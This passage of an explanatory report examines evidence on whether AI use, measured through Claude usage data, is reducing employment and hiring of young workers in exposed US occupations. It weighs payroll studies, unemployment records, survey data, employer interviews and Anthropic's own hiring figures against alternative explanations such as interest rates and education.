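| 31–34 | −1.7 | +1.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |
| 35–40 | −1.4 | +0.4 | **−1.8** | −1.2 |
| 41–49 | −0.8 | **+2.4** | −0.8 | **+2.4** |
| 50 and over | −0.6 | +1.5 | −0.4 | **+1.4** |

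Employment trends for young workers were worse in occupations where people delegate more to Claude, and the association is weaker for older workers. The later labels are a useful check because they include API traffic, which the March 2025 labels left out.

Augmented use was not associated with job losses, and the small employment gains went to older workers. It made no detectable difference for people under 40, so these results don't suggest that it created jobs for people starting out.

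### Why comparing occupations helps

The overall 57% is a single number with nothing to compare it to. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had data on more than 600 occupations, so they could check whether young workers fared worse in occupations where people delegated more to AI. Payroll records also reflect layoffs and hiring freezes, which chats don't show.

Comparing occupations also avoids some of the labeling problems. Suppose Claude's labels overstate automation's share of conversations by 5 percentage points in every occupation. The overall split would shift by 5 points, but the differences between occupations, and therefore the regression result, would not change. The study's table could have been the same if augmentation's overall share had been 43% instead of 57%.

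Errors that affect only some occupations are more of a problem. If feedback loops, which were almost entirely coding, counted as augmentation, programmers would drop far down the automation ranking, and software development is one of the fields where young workers' employment fell. The researchers found that the gap between more and less exposed occupations remains when they leave out computer jobs, but they used the ratings from Eloundou's team for that check, not Claude's labels.

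The timing is also a problem, because the labels date from 2025 and 2026, while the employment changes start in 2022. Some of the delegation might be a result of reduced hiring, if firms that had already stopped hiring juniors gave their leftover tasks to Claude.

Delegating a task to AI doesn't by itself mean that an industry needs fewer workers, but how people use AI can still indicate what kind of work it is taking over. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that AI is taking over routine work that is easy to check, which used to be a reason to hire beginners. People can delegate that kind of work entirely. The researchers also found that young workers' employment grew more slowly in jobs that rely on textbook knowledge, although this pattern was no longer significant once they accounted for education.

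A gap between occupations does not measure total job losses. If young people who would have become programmers become nurses instead, the gap widens while total employment stays the same. In the ADP sample, growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the decline in more exposed ones, and total employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by only 1.9%.

### Education, interest rates and timing

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the decline. The biggest challenge to a causal interpretation is education. In the version of their sample that goes back to 2018, young workers' employment grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. When the researchers compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the difference fell to 9 points and was only marginally significant.

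Which figure is better depends on why graduates' jobs suffered. If it was because AI is good at what universities teach, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. If it was for some other reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the adjustment is right. The regression with Claude's labels doesn't adjust for education, so the 9.8-point figure may also be too high.

The size of the decline may also be specific to ADP's customers, which are larger than typical US firms. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 percentage points in the ADP data. It was only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a government household survey, and was not distinguishable from zero. The two sources match closely for professional, information and financial services and differ mainly for education, health and public administration, where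 changes in the survey's weights may explain part of the difference.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) also concede in *No Widespread Displacement*, their summary of the revision, that estimates accounting for each firm's overall hiring now depend more on how they set up the analysis.

A more direct objection is that the chance that workers in the most AI-exposed occupations were claiming unemployment benefits started rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and levelled off afterwards. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) estimated this chance for each occupation in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, using monthly unemployment insurance records from January 2015 to October 2025. They found the same pattern with a measure of exposure based on Claude use.

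Frank and colleagues think interest rates are a plausible cause, since the US Federal Reserve started raising them in March 2022. When they left rates out of their model, exposed occupations appeared to face a large increase in risk after ChatGPT. When they allowed rates to affect exposed occupations differently from other occupations, the extra effect after ChatGPT was no longer significant.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tested interest rates and got nearly the opposite result. Their estimate for young workers barely changed when they accounted for rates, from 17.9 to 17.8 points. However, they estimated each occupation's sensitivity to rates using changes before 2020, and they acknowledge that this mostly captures effects on industries that produce goods. It could easily miss how higher rates affected software companies.

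Benefit claims also can't settle a dispute about hiring, because new graduates who never found a job often can't claim. Frank and colleagues therefore examined more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onwards entered jobs exposed to AI at lower rates than earlier classes, and this gap also opened before ChatGPT. Graduates whose courses covered more of what language models can do had shorter job searches after ChatGPT, which suggests that AI had not made their skills worthless.

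This is good evidence against blaming AI for the whole decline. It is weaker evidence about the recent part of the decline, because the LinkedIn data on job starts end in December 2024 and the benefit records end in October 2025. The payroll gap kept widening until June 2026, after interest rates had stabilised and then fallen. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs rose by about 13 points relative to less exposed jobs during the pandemic, then fell by about 30. A return to normal could explain the first 13 points of that fall, but not the other 17.

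Remote work is one possible explanation for the gap, since it may make beginners harder to train. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that it explained little of the gap, but they cite another team that used data from online profiles and job postings and found it explained much more. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' own data, the decline was steepest in the states with the heaviest Claude use relative to their workforce. That is consistent with an effect of AI, but those states may differ in other ways.

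### Employment and unemployment overall

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre that also uses Anthropic's data, has found no effect in the labour market as a whole. If AI were automating jobs at scale, the share of people working in the most vulnerable occupations should fall. *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, a Brookings article by researchers on the project, reports that this share was broadly stable over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release.

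The Yale lab found that neither automation nor augmentation was related to changes in employment or unemployment, according to *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market*, beSpacific's repost of its findings. The lab still saw no connection in June 2026, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*.

Yale's result and the payroll study's can both be true, even though they seem to conflict. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) reports that workers aged 22–25 make up 7.4% of the ADP sample. If an occupation with that share of young workers loses a tenth of them and nobody else, its total employment falls by only 0.7%. A change that small could easily go unnoticed in data on workers of all ages.

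Anthropic ran its own test in *Labor market impacts of AI* (March 2026), using a new measure called "observed exposure", which estimates how much of an occupation's work already appears in Claude usage. A task counts if a language model could in theory speed it up and if enough work-related use of Claude involves it. Automated use gets full weight and augmented use gets half. Anthropic then averages across the occupation's tasks, weighting each by the share of working time it takes.

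A job's observed exposure is the share of its time taken by tasks that people automate with Claude, plus half the share taken by tasks they do together with Claude. If the first share is 50%, the second is 20%, and people do the rest of the job without Claude, its exposure is 60%. Computer programmers have the highest exposure, at 75%, while 30% of workers have an exposure of zero.

Because augmented use gets half weight, a job in which people used Claude for everything, but only in augmented ways, would score 50%, while a job with no Claude use would score zero. Anthropic therefore treats augmentation as a smaller risk to jobs than automation, not as protection. It chose the weight by judgement rather than from employment data. If anything, the payroll study's near-zero results for augmentation would support a lower weight.

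Anthropic then used the government's monthly household survey to compare unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers with unemployment among those with zero exposure. The gap had grown slightly since ChatGPT's release, but the increase was too small to distinguish from zero. The test could detect a difference of about 1 percentage point. Unemployment in the exposed group was around 3%, so the test would have detected a doubling but could have missed a rise to 3.5%.

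Unemployment is also a poor measure of what happens to people who have yet to start a career. Anthropic pointed out that many of them have no previous occupation in the survey, and that some stop looking for work, so it also measured how often people aged 22–25 started new jobs. Each month, about 2% of them started a job in an occupation with zero exposure, and that rate changed little over time. The rate for highly exposed occupations was on average 14% lower than in 2022, a drop that was "just barely statistically significant". There was no such drop for workers over 25.

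This result agrees with the payroll study but uses a different source of employment data, so it is more valuable than its significance level suggests. According to a policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, other researchers have found similar effects on young workers' hiring in the US and UK since 2022. Anthropic also noted more harmless possible explanations, such as young people staying in their current jobs or going back to school.

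AI has had little visible effect on pay so far. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base salaries between jobs more and less exposed to AI, though their figures leave out bonuses and shares. Frank and colleagues cite Danish research that found no measurable effect on earnings, even in workplaces where nearly everyone used chatbots.

### Hiring at companies that use Claude

Employers describe the same pattern of slower hiring with few layoffs. For Anthropic's November 2026 study, *Working with AI*, Wilmers, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) conducted 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Neely (2026), in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*, reports that two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, and only two described someone losing a job because their position was eliminated. Most of the reductions in hiring came from companies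 that expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed, and about a third came from not replacing people who resigned.

Layoff counts also leave out contractors. Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, reports that nine of the companies had cut outsourced work such as software development, customer service and legal services. These contractors lost work even though the companies had not laid off any of their own employees.

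One company decided it could do without junior analysts because its executives could now query databases themselves with Claude's help. A conversation in which an executive refines a query over several messages would probably count as augmentation in the Index, even though the company no longer needs the analyst. Neely adds that juniors learn what to question in the results by writing and defending such queries.

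The interviews can't show how common any of this is. Faisal (2026), in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, notes that Anthropic chose the companies for their range rather than to be representative. All were paying customers, so the interviews left out companies that had tried Claude and given up. Managers may also credit AI for cuts they would have made anyway, which Frank and colleagues discuss as "AI washing".

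Anthropic had reported a similar change among its own staff a month earlier. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that the company was hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff as its use of AI agents grew. By August, employees' agents logged six hours for every hour an employee worked. Hiring managers increasingly looked for judgement and the ability to work independently, and less for technical knowledge.

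Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), which relays a Guardian report, says entry-level hires fell from nearly 30% of technical hires to 9% after March 2025. The share can fall that far even if the number of junior hires barely changes. For example, a company that went from 30 juniors among 100 technical hires to 27 among 300 would have hired only three fewer juniors.

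Anthropic is also an unusual employer, with early access to its own models and staff who know them well. The researchers suggest it could be a leading indicator for other companies, which is possible, but a trucking firm may never organise its work like an AI lab. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in publicising how much work they do. Outside researchers told the Guardian they doubted Anthropic's motives for publishing the report, since the company was expected to list its shares within weeks.

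### What Claude users expect

For its June 2026 report, Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 Claude users on how they thought AI would affect their work, and linked their answers to how they used Claude. Ten percent thought they were likely or very likely to lose their job within a year. Anthropic puts this slightly below the normal rate of job loss in the US, although people in steady office jobs would usually expect a lower rate. Of the people who thought they would lose their job, 38% gave AI as a reason, or roughly 4% of everyone surveyed.

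Survey respondents were more worried about their junior colleagues. More than a third put the chance of a junior colleague losing their job within the year at over 60%. These are expectations, and payroll records will be a better guide to whether juniors keep their jobs. So far the slowdown has mostly affected people who were never hired, and questions about colleagues don't cover them.

The people who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay, their job security and their chances of finding new work. This seems to conflict with the payroll study, in which young workers did worst in the occupations with the most delegation. Enthusiasts may simply delegate more, although the result hardly changed when Anthropic accounted for how long people had used Claude. The sample also left out people with fewer than five recent sessions, which probably removed many who had little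 use for Claude or had already lost the job they used it for.

The survey compares individuals, while the payroll study compares occupations. When Anthropic grouped answers from its earlier interviews with 81,000 users by occupation, worry rose with observed exposure. People in the most exposed quarter mentioned a threat to their job three times as often as those in the least exposed. Within an exposed occupation, the people who are best at delegating may still do well. A senior developer who leaves most of the coding to Claude could be right both to expect higher pay and to worry about the junior developers on the team.
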